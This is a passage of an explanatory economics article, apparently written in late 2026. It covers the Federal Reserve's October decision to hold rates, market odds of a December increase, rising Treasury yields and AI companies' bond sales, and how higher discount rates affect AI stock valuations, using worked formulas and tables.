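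Cook, a Biden appointee, voted for higher rates while Trump was trying to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court ruled in June that she could stay in office while the case continued, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). In late October the White House was preparing a hearing on the dismissal, Irwin reported.

The published arguments for holding rates in October make economic sense without any political motive, although the decision could look like a favor to the president because it came six days before the midterm elections. The committee kept the range higher than it had been in the summer, and nearly all the officials expected to raise the rate by a quarter point in December, according to ABC News.

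### The case for waiting

The officials who wanted to hold argued that more data would be valuable before another increase, according to 杨 (2026), in *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护*. By waiting until mid-December, they would see two more monthly reports on consumer prices and learn more about the effects of the September increase, which had barely had time to work. According to Gioino, Warsh told reporters that most officials thought the "monetary medicine" was "starting to work some" but had reached no firm conclusions.

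Officials could also wait because investors already expected rates to rise in December and again in 2027. Some officials considered that path about right. Several of them thought this agreement made it less risky to wait, according to the minutes quoted by Rogers. Longer-term rates rise when investors expect the Fed to raise rates, so borrowers start paying more before the committee votes.

The direct effect of the delay was small. A company with a $1 million loan whose interest rate follows the Federal Reserve's would save about $340 if a quarter-point increase came seven weeks later. The larger risk was that investors would stop expecting the increase.

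That risk made Warsh's communication style important. Reuters reported that he prefers a "quieter" Federal Reserve and opposes firm commitments about future decisions. But the case for waiting was strongest if investors remained sure that rates would rise. Hammack thought officials should explain how they would react to new data, which would give investors something to rely on without promising a particular decision.

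Outside economists also questioned the delay. Aubrey Woessner, another economist at Indeed, told Gioino that the hold was "a bit hard to square" with the committee's repeated pledge to restore stable prices. Some officials who supported the hold also had doubts, and a few called it "a close call" in the minutes.

### The case for raising at once

According to the minutes, some officials favored an increase in October because inflation was too high and they saw "few signs of it abating". A few warned that waiting could allow inflation to become entrenched or require "a larger and more disruptive tightening later". Only Cook and Hammack formally dissented, so the others who favored an increase either had no vote or went along with the majority.

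Hammack had made the same case in public two weeks before the meeting. On 12 October Hammack said that energy "isn't the whole story" and that companies in the Cleveland Fed's district planned to raise prices faster than their own costs were rising. Hammack preferred small rate increases made fairly quickly to a large correction later. Three days later Hammack warned of an "inflationary mindset", in which people come to expect persistent price increases and the central bank has to raise rates even more, according to Derby (2026), *Fed's Hammack warns inflation expectations deterioration could require Fed response*.

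The companies' plans are better evidence of this mindset than the wage figures, which showed little sign of it. But the plans are anecdotes from one region, and Hammack's own staff put underlying inflation in the mid-to-high 2 percent range, well below the headline rate.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a rate of almost 4 percent was high enough to slow the economy. Economists usually judge this by the real interest rate *r*, which is roughly the stated rate *i* minus inflation *π*:

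$$r \approx i - \pi$$

A borrower who pays 4 percent interest while prices and incomes rise 4 percent a year pays a real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation, of zero. The middle of the Federal Reserve's range was 3.875 percent. Subtracting September's inflation of 3.6 percent on the Commerce Department's index gives a real rate of only about 0.3 percent. Using underlying inflation of 2.7 percent, in line with the estimate by Hammack's staff, gives about 1.2 percent, and using the 2 percent inflation that investors expected in the long run gives about 1.9 percent.

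The first of these calculations supports the dissenters. Consumer price inflation rose by 1.3 points between February and September, while the Federal Reserve raised its rate by only a quarter point. Adjusted for current inflation, the cost of borrowing therefore fell by about one percentage point during the war, even after the September increase.

The last calculation gives more support to waiting. If people expected inflation to return to 2 percent, the real cost of a long loan had risen slightly. But that expectation depended on the public continuing to trust the Federal Reserve, and the dissenters feared that delay would weaken that trust.

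Cook explained the October dissent on 20 November, one of the two worst days of the AI sell-off. Cook argued that falling behind on inflation could force the committee into more and larger rate increases later, which could strain the financial system and harm households needlessly, as 杨 reported. Cook said the Federal Reserve did not have the "luxury" of patience, according to Arancibia (2026), in *Gobernadora de la Fed, Lisa Cook, destacó que Chile está en una*.

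Cook also argued that current rates were doing little to restrain AI investment, which had become an important source of inflation. Hammack had made a similar point in October, saying technology investment was going full speed ahead despite higher borrowing costs. But other parts of the economy were already suffering. ABC News reported that mortgage rates had passed 7 percent and home sales had withered.

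This uneven effect is a problem for both sides. The Federal Reserve cannot set separate rates for data centers and home buyers, and an increase large enough to slow AI investment would probably hurt the housing market first. But if the committee keeps rates low enough to protect home buyers, AI companies can continue to bid up the prices of chips and electrical equipment.

Opinion at the Fed moved toward the dissenters in November. Christopher Waller, a governor who had voted to hold in October, said on 18 November that inflation was heading in the wrong direction and spreading to more goods and services. He now wanted a half-point increase in December. The minutes published that day showed that a "vast majority" of the 19 officials feared that inflation could persist even if gasoline kept getting cheaper and the effects of tariffs and the AI buildout faded.

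## How much further did investors expect rates to rise?

By early December, investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by another quarter point, to a range of 4 to 4.25 percent, at the end of its meeting on 8 and 9 December. Five weeks earlier, they had put the chance of no change at nearly 30 percent.

### Reading expectations from futures prices

Traders bet on the overnight rate with federal funds futures. Each contract pays out according to the average federal funds rate in one calendar month. Its price is 100 minus the average rate that traders expect, so a price of 96 means they expect a rate of 4 percent.

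Suppose the overnight rate is 3.88 percent and the December contract costs 95.98. The price implies an average rate of 4.02 percent for the month, 0.14 points above the current rate. A quarter-point increase on 9 December would take effect the next day and apply to 22 of the month's 31 days, so it would raise the December average by about 0.177 points. The probability *p* of an increase is the rise that traders expect divided by the rise that a certain increase would produce:

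$$p = \frac{(100 - 95.98) - 3.88}{0.25 \times \frac{22}{31}} = \frac{0.14}{0.177} \approx 79\%$$

The exchange company CME publishes such probabilities through its FedWatch tool. It assigns probability only to the two outcomes closest to the expected rate. If futures prices imply a rise of 26 basis points, it divides the probability between a quarter-point and a half-point increase and gives no change a probability of zero. FedWatch therefore showed a 100 percent chance of an increase in early December, although some traders probably still thought the committee might leave rates unchanged. Futures prices also include some compensation for risk, so the probabilities are approximate.

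### The odds of a December increase

Traders gave the September rate increase a 92 percent probability the day before the decision, according to China Daily's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026). They were nearly as confident of a December increase until the October meeting. On the morning of 28 October the odds were 86 percent, Irwin reported, and officials had signaled that they might well raise rates again by the end of the year, though they were in no hurry.

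That confidence fell after the committee voted to hold rates. Warsh said restoring stable prices depended on a consistent approach, not on a deadline or a single report (EconoTimes, *Fed Holds Rates at 3.75% to 4% as Warsh Seeks More Evidence*, 2026). By 31 October, markets put the probability of a December increase lower, at 70.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase*, 2026).

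The election and the fall in AI stocks on 5 November barely changed the odds of a December rate increase, which stood at 72.8 percent on 6 November, just before the October jobs figures came out, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Put December Fed Increase Odds at 72.8% Before Jobs Report* (2026). Traders expected little more in January. They saw a 63 percent chance that rates would have risen by a quarter point in total by then, and only a 15 percent chance of a half point.

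Economic news then restored investors' confidence that rates would rise. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October, when economists had expected 70,000. *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong* (Remsburg, 2026) puts the odds of an increase at 82 percent after the jobs report came out that day. A few days later, October inflation was also reported above forecasts. By the early hours of 18 November, FedWatch gave a 95.4 percent chance of a quarter-point increase and a 4.6 percent chance of a half point, according to *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Waller's call for a half-point increase and the October minutes came later that day.

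The market fall of 20 November did not create lasting hope that the Federal Reserve would hold rates down to help shareholders. Bettors on the website Polymarket put the odds of a December rate increase at 95 percent on 29 November, according to EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026). Stocks had partly recovered by then, so those odds are weak evidence of what traders thought during the worst of the fall. Inflation also gave the Federal Reserve no reason to stop raising rates. Core prices on the Commerce Department's index were 3.3 percent higher in October than a year earlier, slightly more than economists had expected.

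On 4 December the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Pricing Puts December Rate-Hike Odds at 92.6%* (2026). The odds of a quarter-point increase then rose from 87.5 to 94.9 percent, according to Eastmoney's *CME FedWatch：美联储12月加息预期仍为100% 但50个基点概率明显回落* (2026). The whole gain came from traders who had been betting on a half-point increase and now expected a smaller one.

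| Date (2026) | Moment | Quarter point | Half point | Expected rise in December (basis points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Before the October decision | 86% | – | 21.5 | Irwin |
| 31 October | After the decision to hold | 70.7% | – | 17.7 | EconoTimes |
| 6 November | Before the October jobs report | 72.8% | – | 18.2 | EconoTimes |
| 6 November | After the October jobs report | 82% | – | 20.5 | Remsburg |
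| 18 November | Before the minutes | 95.4% | 4.6% | 26.2 | EconoTimes |
| 4 December | Before the November jobs report | 87.5% | 12.5% | 28.1 | Eastmoney |
| 4 December | After the November jobs report | 94.9% | 5.1% | 26.3 | Eastmoney |

The expected rise in the table is the sum of each possible increase multiplied by its probability. It varied by only about 10 basis points over the period, even though headlines about the odds changed a lot.

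In early December, traders reduced their bets on further rate increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week's Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). But on Kalshi, another betting market, a further increase was still the most likely outcome for January, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026).

### Why long-term yields can rise faster than the Federal Reserve's rate

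An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year Treasury or lend overnight again and again. The Treasury has to pay about as much as investors expect to earn from ten years of overnight loans. It usually has to pay something extra as well, because its owner loses money if inflation or interest rates turn out higher than expected. Economists call this extra return the term premium. The ten-year yield is therefore roughly

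$$y_{10} \approx \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{10}}{10} + TP$$

where each *r* is the average overnight rate that investors expect in one of the ten years and *TP* is the term premium.

A quarter-point increase that the Federal Reserve reverses after a year adds only 2.5 basis points to the ten-year yield. But if investors start to expect the overnight rate to be half a point higher for the whole decade, the yield rises by 50 basis points, even if the Federal Reserve has not yet raised rates.

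Economists estimate the two parts with statistical models because neither is directly observable. Karoui used one for the asset manager PIMCO in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*. The ten-year yield rose by about 51 basis points between the eve of the war and late May. Higher expected rates accounted for 38 of those points and a higher term premium for 13. Expectations of tighter policy had therefore raised borrowing costs more than three months before the Federal Reserve's first increase.

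### The path of the ten-year yield

Long-term yields rose quickly in late summer. In August the thirty-year yield reached its highest level since 2007, and the Treasury Department responded within a day by expanding its buybacks of long-term bonds, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). In a buyback the government buys its own bonds from investors, which supports their price and so holds down their yield.

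The ten-year Treasury yield kept rising despite the buybacks. On 2 September it reached its highest level since November 2023 (Revell 2026, *Treasury yields hover near multi-year highs*). By 15 September it was 5.04 percent, the highest since July 2007, China Daily reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that day that the increase could have been worse without the government's intervention (Ruberry 2026, *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007*).

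The Federal Reserve raised its rate the next day, and the ten-year yield kept rising. It was 5.29 percent on 30 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October*, 2026). Within two days it had reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002 (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Yields set new highs on 7 October (Kiplinger, *Stocks Fall as Treasury Yields Hit New Highs*). Traders had already expected the September rate increase, so it explains little of the yield's additional 30 basis points. Investors must have raised their rate forecasts for later years or asked for a larger term premium.

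The yield had fallen to 4.94 percent by 30 October. The Associated Press reported yields of 4.95 percent on election night and 4.84 percent on 5 November. A week later the yield was back above 5 percent as oil prices rose, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026). On 20 November it fell to 4.93 percent, about 40 basis points below its level at the start of October.

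### Inflation, growth and government borrowing

While the rise was happening, investors attributed it to high inflation and oil prices, a solid US economy, and governments that kept spending much more than they collected (Choe, 2026, *Rising bond yields rattle markets worldwide and overshadow hopes for AI stocks*).

The war was probably the main reason yields rose in the spring, when, by Karoui's estimate, investors were mostly raising their forecasts for the Federal Reserve's rate. Oil prices explain the movement in yields less well in the autumn. Brent rose from about 101 dollars a barrel on 1 October to nearly 115 on 29 October, yet the ten-year yield fell by about a third of a percentage point over the month. Investors may have bought Treasuries for safety as technology stocks fell.

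Strong growth raises yields because businesses want to borrow more and the Federal Reserve can keep its rate high without causing a recession. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, EconoTimes reported.

Government borrowing raises yields because investors want a higher return for holding more bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management considered this one of the main causes of the rise in yields. US government debt had passed 40 trillion dollars, and the annual deficit was well above 6 percent of GDP. Japanese investors, who had long bought Treasuries at almost any price, could now earn attractive yields at home.

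Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, made the strongest case for blaming higher yields on government borrowing. Every dollar borrowed must come from someone else's savings, at home or abroad. During the internet boom around 2000, companies outside finance switched from saving to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing matched all US borrowing from abroad. In early 2026 such companies still saved more than they borrowed, and the government was the large borrower.

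This comparison is useful, but its data ended in March, before the late-summer rise in yields. The data also combine AI companies with thousands of others, so heavy borrowing by a few companies can be masked by the savings of the rest.

### Did AI spending help raise rates?

In August many investors and analysts thought that borrowing by AI companies was playing a growing role in the rise in Treasury yields, according to National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). If they were right, the industry helped raise the interest rates that later weighed on its shares. The Federal Reserve's staff had already blamed the AI buildout for some of the inflation that led to the September rate increase. AI companies can also raise long-term yields directly, by competing with the government for investors' money.

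Hyperscalers compete with the Treasury most strongly for long-term money. A data center's building and power connections can last 20 or 30 years, so its owner wants to fix the interest rate for a long time, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). According to Karoui's figures, hyperscalers sold 13 percent of the ten-year dollar bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings in the first five months of 2026, but more than 30 percent of the thirty-year bonds. The buyers are often pension funds and insurers that would otherwise hold thirty-year Treasuries.

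Long bonds strain the market more than short ones because their prices fall further when yields rise. Duration measures this sensitivity. *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, estimated that AI companies would sell about 300 billion dollars of bonds in 2026. These bonds would carry as much interest-rate risk as 360 billion dollars of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the risk in the Treasury's sales. By June, Ramaswamy had raised the estimate of that share to about 15 percent, BNN Bloomberg reported.

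AMRO, an organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, used daily prices to test whether AI companies' bond sales raise Treasury yields, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). It examined 14 sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield rose about 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. The term premium rose 2.5 basis points more, which fits the idea that investors want a higher return for absorbing more long-term debt.

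If none of these effects had faded, the 14 sales would together have added about 53 basis points to the ten-year yield over almost four years. The lasting effect was probably much smaller, because research by the Bank for International Settlements, which AMRO's economists cite, suggests that such effects are short-lived. But investors often know that a big sale is coming, so part of the effect may occur before the announcement.

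AMRO found no significant change in expected inflation on those days. But this is a weak test of whether AI spending raises inflation, because investors may learn little new about the price of chips or electricity from a bond announcement.

AI could also raise yields even if AI companies borrowed nothing, by making people expect to be richer. Someone who expects a much higher income in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. The Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International. About 70 percent of that fifth came from hopes of higher productivity and about 25 percent from AI companies' debt. On these figures, a rise of 100 basis points would include about 14 from the hopes and 5 from the debt.

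The larger of ING's two effects is also the more doubtful. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news, including the release of large new models since 2023. If investors were becoming more hopeful about growth, yields should have risen on those days. However, AMRO's results give ING some support, since real yields, which exclude expected inflation, rose by 3.1 basis points more on days of bond announcements. Both findings could be correct, because a bond sale is news about spending and a new model is news about the technology.

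Brooks treated the first week of November as a natural experiment. The election results made limits on data centers more likely, so if AI had been keeping long-term yields high, they should have fallen. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but Brooks looked at the yield on a ten-year loan that starts ten years from now, which traders can calculate from the yields on existing bonds. If a ten-year bond yields 5 percent and a twenty-year bond yields 5.5 percent, the second ten years must yield about 6 percent. This yield did not fall, and Brooks concluded that government deficits had caused its rise.

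The result counts against a large role for AI, but one week is a short test. Oil prices also dropped that week, and investors were looking for safety. They also may not have expected the election to reduce AI borrowing much. Remsburg noted that the incoming governor of Texas, who had campaigned for a pause on new data centers, reportedly said that projects with permits could go ahead.

Together, the estimates suggest that AI spending made a small contribution to higher long-term yields. TwentyFour Asset Management similarly described hyperscalers' bonds as adding to the pressure on yields rather than causing it, and expected the pressure to last because AI spending was unlikely to peak before 2028. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) was more skeptical, because investors are less likely to treat AI companies' bonds as substitutes for Treasuries as those bonds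 come to look riskier, and higher interest costs may discourage the companies from borrowing.

### The Bank of England and yields abroad

The Bank of England raised its main interest rate on 5 November, for the first time in three years. Its reasons were similar to the Federal Reserve's, as the war had raised inflation in Britain too. The bank said its next moves would depend largely on the conflict, the Associated Press reported. Governor Andrew Bailey said ending the war would be the best thing that could happen.

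Investors had already pushed the yield on ten-year UK government bonds as high as 5.53 percent on 1 October, according to Choe. The News International reported that long-term yields were also rising in Japan and the rest of Europe.

This makes it unlikely that US deficits or US interest-rate policy caused the whole rise. Expensive oil and heavy government borrowing affected many countries at once. AI companies also borrowed internationally, with hyperscalers selling long-term bonds in euros, pounds, yen and Swiss francs, as Karoui noted. Higher yields abroad put further pressure on US bonds, because foreign investors could earn more without buying Treasuries.

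## How do higher interest rates lower the price of AI stocks?

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors will pay today for those profits. They pay less when safe bonds yield more, and the loss is greatest for companies whose profits lie far in the future.

### Discounting step by step

Suppose an investor wants to earn 8 percent a year on a share. This required return is called the discount rate. A payment of 100 dollars due in one year is worth 100 / 1.08, or 92.59 dollars, today, because that amount grows to 100 dollars in a year at 8 percent. If the same payment is due in ten years, the investor divides by 1.08 ten times and gets 46.32 dollars.

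If the discount rate rises to 8.5 percent, the one-year payment loses less than half a percent of its value. The ten-year payment loses 4.5 percent, and a payment due in thirty years loses almost 13 percent.

A share can bring in payments for as long as the company exists. Take a company that will pay its owners *D* dollars per share next year and whose payout then grows at a rate *g* for ever. At a discount rate *r*, the price of the share is

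$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots$$

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). As long as *g* is smaller than *r*, the terms shrink and the endless sum has a simple total:

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

If payouts grow 5 percent a year and the discount rate is 8 percent, the share price is 1 / (0.08 − 0.05), or 33.3, times next year's payout. Investors call this ratio a multiple. If the discount rate rises to 8.5 percent, the multiple falls to 1 / (0.085 − 0.05), or 28.6. The share price falls about 14 percent, even though expected profits haven't changed.

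The same half-point rise does less damage to a company that grows slowly:

| Growth of payouts per year | Multiple at 8% | Multiple at 8.5% | Fall in price | Share of value from payouts more than ten years away (at 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 13.3 | 6.7% | 51% |
| 3% | 20.0 | 18.2 | 9.1% | 62% |
| 5% | 33.3 | 28.6 | 14.3% | 75% |
| 6% | 50.0 | 40.0 | 20.0% | 83% |

A company that pays shareholders nothing for its first ten years is even more sensitive to interest rates. If its payouts then grow by 5 percent a year, the half-point rise cuts its value by 18 percent.

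These examples assume that the discount rate stays higher forever. If it is half a point higher for only ten years and then returns to 8 percent, the company with 5 percent growth loses about 4 percent of its value instead of 14 percent. Temporary Federal Reserve rate increases should therefore lower share prices much less than a lasting rise in long-term yields.

### Why the reason for the rise matters

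The discount rate is the yield on a safe bond plus a premium for the risk of owning shares. If the ten-year Treasury yields 5 percent and investors want 3 percentage points more to own a share, they discount its profits at 8 percent. A half-point rise in the Treasury yield lowers the price by the full 14 percent only if the risk premium and expected growth stay the same, and they often change.

If investors expect inflation to be half a point higher every year, bond yields may rise by half a point. But if a company can raise its own prices at the same pace, its profits will also grow half a point faster, so the gap between *r* and *g* stays the same and the share price doesn't change. Higher oil prices do more harm, because most companies have to pay more for energy and cannot pass on the whole cost.

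Strong economic growth can also raise yields and profits together. Wang (2026), in *Rate Risk and Rate Insurance*, points out that rates tend to rise in good times, when companies earn more, and that the higher earnings offset part of the loss from discounting.

Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, tried to separate these cases. They measured expected growth with professional economists' long-term forecasts, and uncertainty with option prices, which rise when investors fear large swings. They called the part of each rate change that neither measure could explain "pure discounting". It includes changes in how much people want to save and how much money flows in from abroad.

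Across seven large rich economies, the fall in long-term real interest rates since 1990 had almost no relation to the change in share valuations. Only the part of the fall that came from pure discounting passed fully into share prices, and that part explained about 80 percent of the differences between countries. Gormsen and Lazarus attributed only about 35 percent of the fall in US rates to pure discounting.

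Uncertainty can even make yields and share prices fall together. Frightened investors buy government bonds, which lowers yields, and demand a larger premium for holding shares, which lowers share prices. When yields fall for this reason during a stock market crash, shareholders get little relief.

The disagreement over why Treasury yields rose in 2026 therefore matters for AI stocks. Brooks blames investors' growing concern about US public debt. If that is right, yields rose without any expected rise in profits, and shares should have suffered most of the loss that the formula implies. ING estimated that part of the rise came from hopes for AI productivity. If so, those hopes should also have supported AI stocks.

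### Share prices on days of surprise Federal Reserve decisions

Economists measure the effect of interest rates on share prices by looking at moments when the Federal Reserve surprises investors. Just comparing rates with share prices would not isolate that effect, because the same news often moves both.

The best-known study, Bernanke and Kuttner's *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (2005), examines 131 days between June 1989 and December 2002 on which the FOMC met or the Federal Reserve changed its rate. Bernanke and Kuttner used federal funds futures to estimate what traders had expected the day before, then split each decision into an expected part and a surprise.

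A surprise increase of 25 basis points lowered the US stock market by a little over 1 percent that day. Changes that traders had expected had little or no effect. However, the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual days. Without six of them, including two in 2001 when surprise cuts sent shares up by 4 percent or more, the effect fell to about 0.6 percent.

Bernanke and Kuttner also found that share prices reacted mainly when a decision changed where traders expected rates to be three months later. A surprise that only brought forward or delayed an increase had no clear effect. By this reasoning, the FOMC's decision to wait in October should have had little effect on share prices as long as shareholders still expected an increase in December.

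Later researchers narrowed the window to half an hour around each announcement, to exclude other news, and included what officials signaled about future rates. Their estimates are broadly similar. *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium* (Nagel and Xu, 2024) studied 221 scheduled announcements, mostly with daily prices. *The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2026) used the half-hour window. *Cash flow duration, financial constraints, and the stock market sensitivity to monetary policy* (Offner, 2023) reported the largest estimate.

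| Study | Period | Fall in the US stock market after a surprise rise of 25 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Bernanke and Kuttner | 1989–2002 | 1.2% (0.6% without six unusual days) |
| Nagel and Xu | 1995–2022 | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen | 1994–2023 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Offner | 1990–2018 | 2.4% |

Where a study has two estimates, the larger one includes signals about future rates. Offner's figure does too.

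All these effects are much smaller than the formula gives for a permanent rise in the discount rate. A permanent quarter-point rise would cut the price of the company with 5 percent growth by almost 8 percent. The difference is probably because, as Nagel and Xu found, Federal Reserve surprises mostly change the interest rates investors expect for the next five years or so and barely affect expected rates for later years.

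Researchers disagree about why shares fall after a surprise rate increase. Bernanke and Kuttner concluded that shares fall mainly because investors demand a larger risk premium and expect lower dividends, and that changes in real interest rates have very little direct effect. Nagel and Xu tested this with dividend futures, which are contracts on the dividends that large companies will pay in future years. They held the futures prices at their level before each announcement, changed only the bond yields, and recalculated the value of the stock market. The result was close to the actual change in the market, so they attributed nearly all of the effect to yields.

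Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen found a result in between. Yields accounted for about a third of the market's response to surprises in the current rate, and about three quarters when the surprises also included signals about later rates. They argued that Nagel and Xu had probably overstated the role of yields in the half-hour results by assuming that the bonds behind the data lasted longer than they did.

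In Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's data, surprises explained only 6 to 26 percent of the variation in share returns even in that half hour, depending on the measure.

### Are technology stocks more sensitive?

The evidence suggests that technology stocks are more sensitive to interest rates than the market as a whole, though the older estimates are imprecise. In monthly data, Bernanke and Kuttner found that high-tech and telecommunications shares reacted about one and a half times as strongly as the whole market, while energy companies and utilities reacted about half as strongly. But the margins of error were so wide that all ten industries they studied could have had the same sensitivity.

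Offner had far more data, with returns for 8,946 companies around 255 Federal Reserve announcements. He compared growth stocks, which are expensive relative to the assets on a company's books, with cheaper value stocks. Growth stocks fell significantly more after a surprise rate increase, and the difference lasted for several days. The main reason was that their profits lay further in the future, but investors also raised the risk premium on growth stocks more than on value stocks.

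Ordinary changes in interest rates show no such pattern. Gormsen and Lazarus sorted companies by how distant their expected profits were and found that the groups responded about equally to overall rate changes. Companies with distant profits were much more sensitive only to the part of those changes that came from pure discounting. The two results are consistent because Gormsen and Lazarus also found that Federal Reserve surprises change long-term rates mostly through pure discounting. A technology company is therefore more exposed to an unexpectedly strict central bank than to a booming economy that pushes up yields.

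None of these studies examines AI companies separately. Evidence from 29 July 2026 is more direct but much weaker. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged that day, but Warsh insisted on returning inflation to 2 percent. Some of the most popular AI stocks fell sharply between 3 and 3:30 that afternoon, according to Benzinga's *Warsh Hits the AI Trade* (2026). The largest losses were in chips, data centers and other AI infrastructure.

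The short window makes other causes less likely, and the reaction fits the finding that signals about future rates matter. But Benzinga listed the ten biggest losers, so its list exaggerates the effect on AI stocks in general. *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues, 2025) shows that large Federal Reserve surprises have become more common again in recent years, which should make better estimates possible.

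### How expensive were AI stocks before the sell-off?

Nvidia's market value was close to 6 trillion dollars on 6 October. In the quarter that ended later that month, its revenue was 115.8 billion dollars, more than double the figure a year earlier (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026), and its profit was 65.3 billion dollars (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). At that rate, Nvidia would earn about 261 billion dollars a year, so investors were paying about 23 times its yearly profit.

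That was not extreme. In Offner's data, an index of large US growth stocks traded at an average of about 25 times earnings between 1995 and 2018, and the S&P 500 averaged just under 20 from 1990. Those averages probably use the previous year's profits, and on that basis Nvidia would have looked more expensive because its profits were growing fast.

If Nvidia eventually pays out all its profits, a price of 23 times earnings corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 percentage points between the discount rate and its growth rate. By this measure, Nvidia was less sensitive to interest rates than the company in the example with 5 percent growth. The larger risk was that its profits would not last. If they halved, the same share price would be 46 times earnings.

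Nvidia is also a poor guide to other AI stocks. A neocloud that spends more than it earns can't be usefully valued as a multiple of its profits, and nearly all its value depends on what it will earn once its data centers are built and its debts are under control.

### How large a fall could the autumn rise in yields explain?

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 30 basis points between mid-September and early October. The effect on share prices depends on how long investors expected the increase to last and how far in the future they expected the profits to come. Gormsen and Lazarus estimated that the US market behaves like a bond with a duration of about 20 years, so a rise of 1 percentage point in the pure discounting part of yields lowers share prices by about 20 percent.

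| Assumption | Fall in price from a rise of 30 basis points |
|---|---|
| Payouts grow 5% a year; the discount rate stays higher for ten years | 2.4% |
| The US market as a whole, with a duration of 20 years | 6% |
| Nvidia at 23 times profit; the discount rate stays higher for ever | 6.5% |
| Payouts grow 5% a year; the discount rate stays higher for ever | 9% |
| Payouts grow 6% a year; the discount rate stays higher for ever | 13% |

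The rise in interest rates would have lowered the share prices of large AI companies by an estimated 6 to 9 percent if its only effect was to make investors discount future profits more heavily. The true effect was probably smaller, since part of the rise may have reflected inflation or stronger growth. By comparison, the Nasdaq Composite fell 18 percent between its record and 20 November.

The timing of the rise in yields is a bigger problem than its size for the view that higher rates caused the fall in AI stocks. Yields rose before the stocks' record on 6 October and mostly fell after it. On 20 November the ten-year yield was at least 35 basis points lower than on the day of the record, and also lower than in mid-September. If the shares have a duration of 20 years, a decline of 35 basis points should have raised their prices by about 7 percent. Lower expected profits or a larger risk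 premium must have more than canceled this gain.

Changes in the expected path of the Federal Reserve's rate do not explain the rest of the fall. Traders gave the September increase a 92 percent chance the day before, so the surprise was only about 2 basis points. On Bernanke and Kuttner's estimate, that would lower the market by less than a tenth of a percent. Between 31 October and 18 November, the increase that traders expected in December grew by about 8.5 basis points. Even on Offner's higher estimate, that would cause a fall of only 0.8 percent.

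Investors might have reacted six weeks late to the high yields of early October, but such a delay would be unusual. Treasury yields are public and change every minute, and the studies of Federal Reserve surprises find that share prices respond within minutes or days. A large sale of new shares can, however, make investors reconsider prices they had accepted. Croucher argues that Anthropic's first sale of shares on 19 November tested what AI was worth with the ten-year yield near 5 percent and the Federal Reserve still raising rates.

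Yardeni (2026) reports in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* that company earnings outside the United States were still rising during the first week of the sell-off, while share valuations fell. In the formula, a lower valuation multiple means that the gap between the discount rate and expected growth has widened. Brooks found that the sell-off had essentially no effect on long-term Treasury yields that week, so the gap more likely widened because investors wanted more compensation for risk or expected slower growth.

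### If high rates hurt AI stocks, why did they reach records?

The Composite set its record three weeks after the Federal Reserve raised its rate, when the ten-year yield was above 5.25 percent. This seems to contradict the idea that high rates hurt technology stocks.

The usual reply is that rates were only one influence on prices and that rising hopes for profits outweighed them. In the formula, if the discount rate rises from 8 to 8.5 percent while expected growth rises from 5 to 5.6 percent, the multiple increases from 33.3 to 34.5. The share reaches a new high, but the multiple would have been 41.7 if the discount rate had stayed at 8 percent.

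*The Response of Equity Yields to a Long-Run Shock* (2026) supports this reply. It finds that news of stronger long-run growth raises the dividends investors expect, especially from growth companies, and leaves discount rates largely unchanged. In October, other parts of the stock market looked much weaker than AI companies, whose gains had made up for declines in financial, health care and consumer companies (Rao, 2026, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*). High rates may have contributed to those declines, but AI companies were growing unusually fast, and their growth could offset the effect of high rates.

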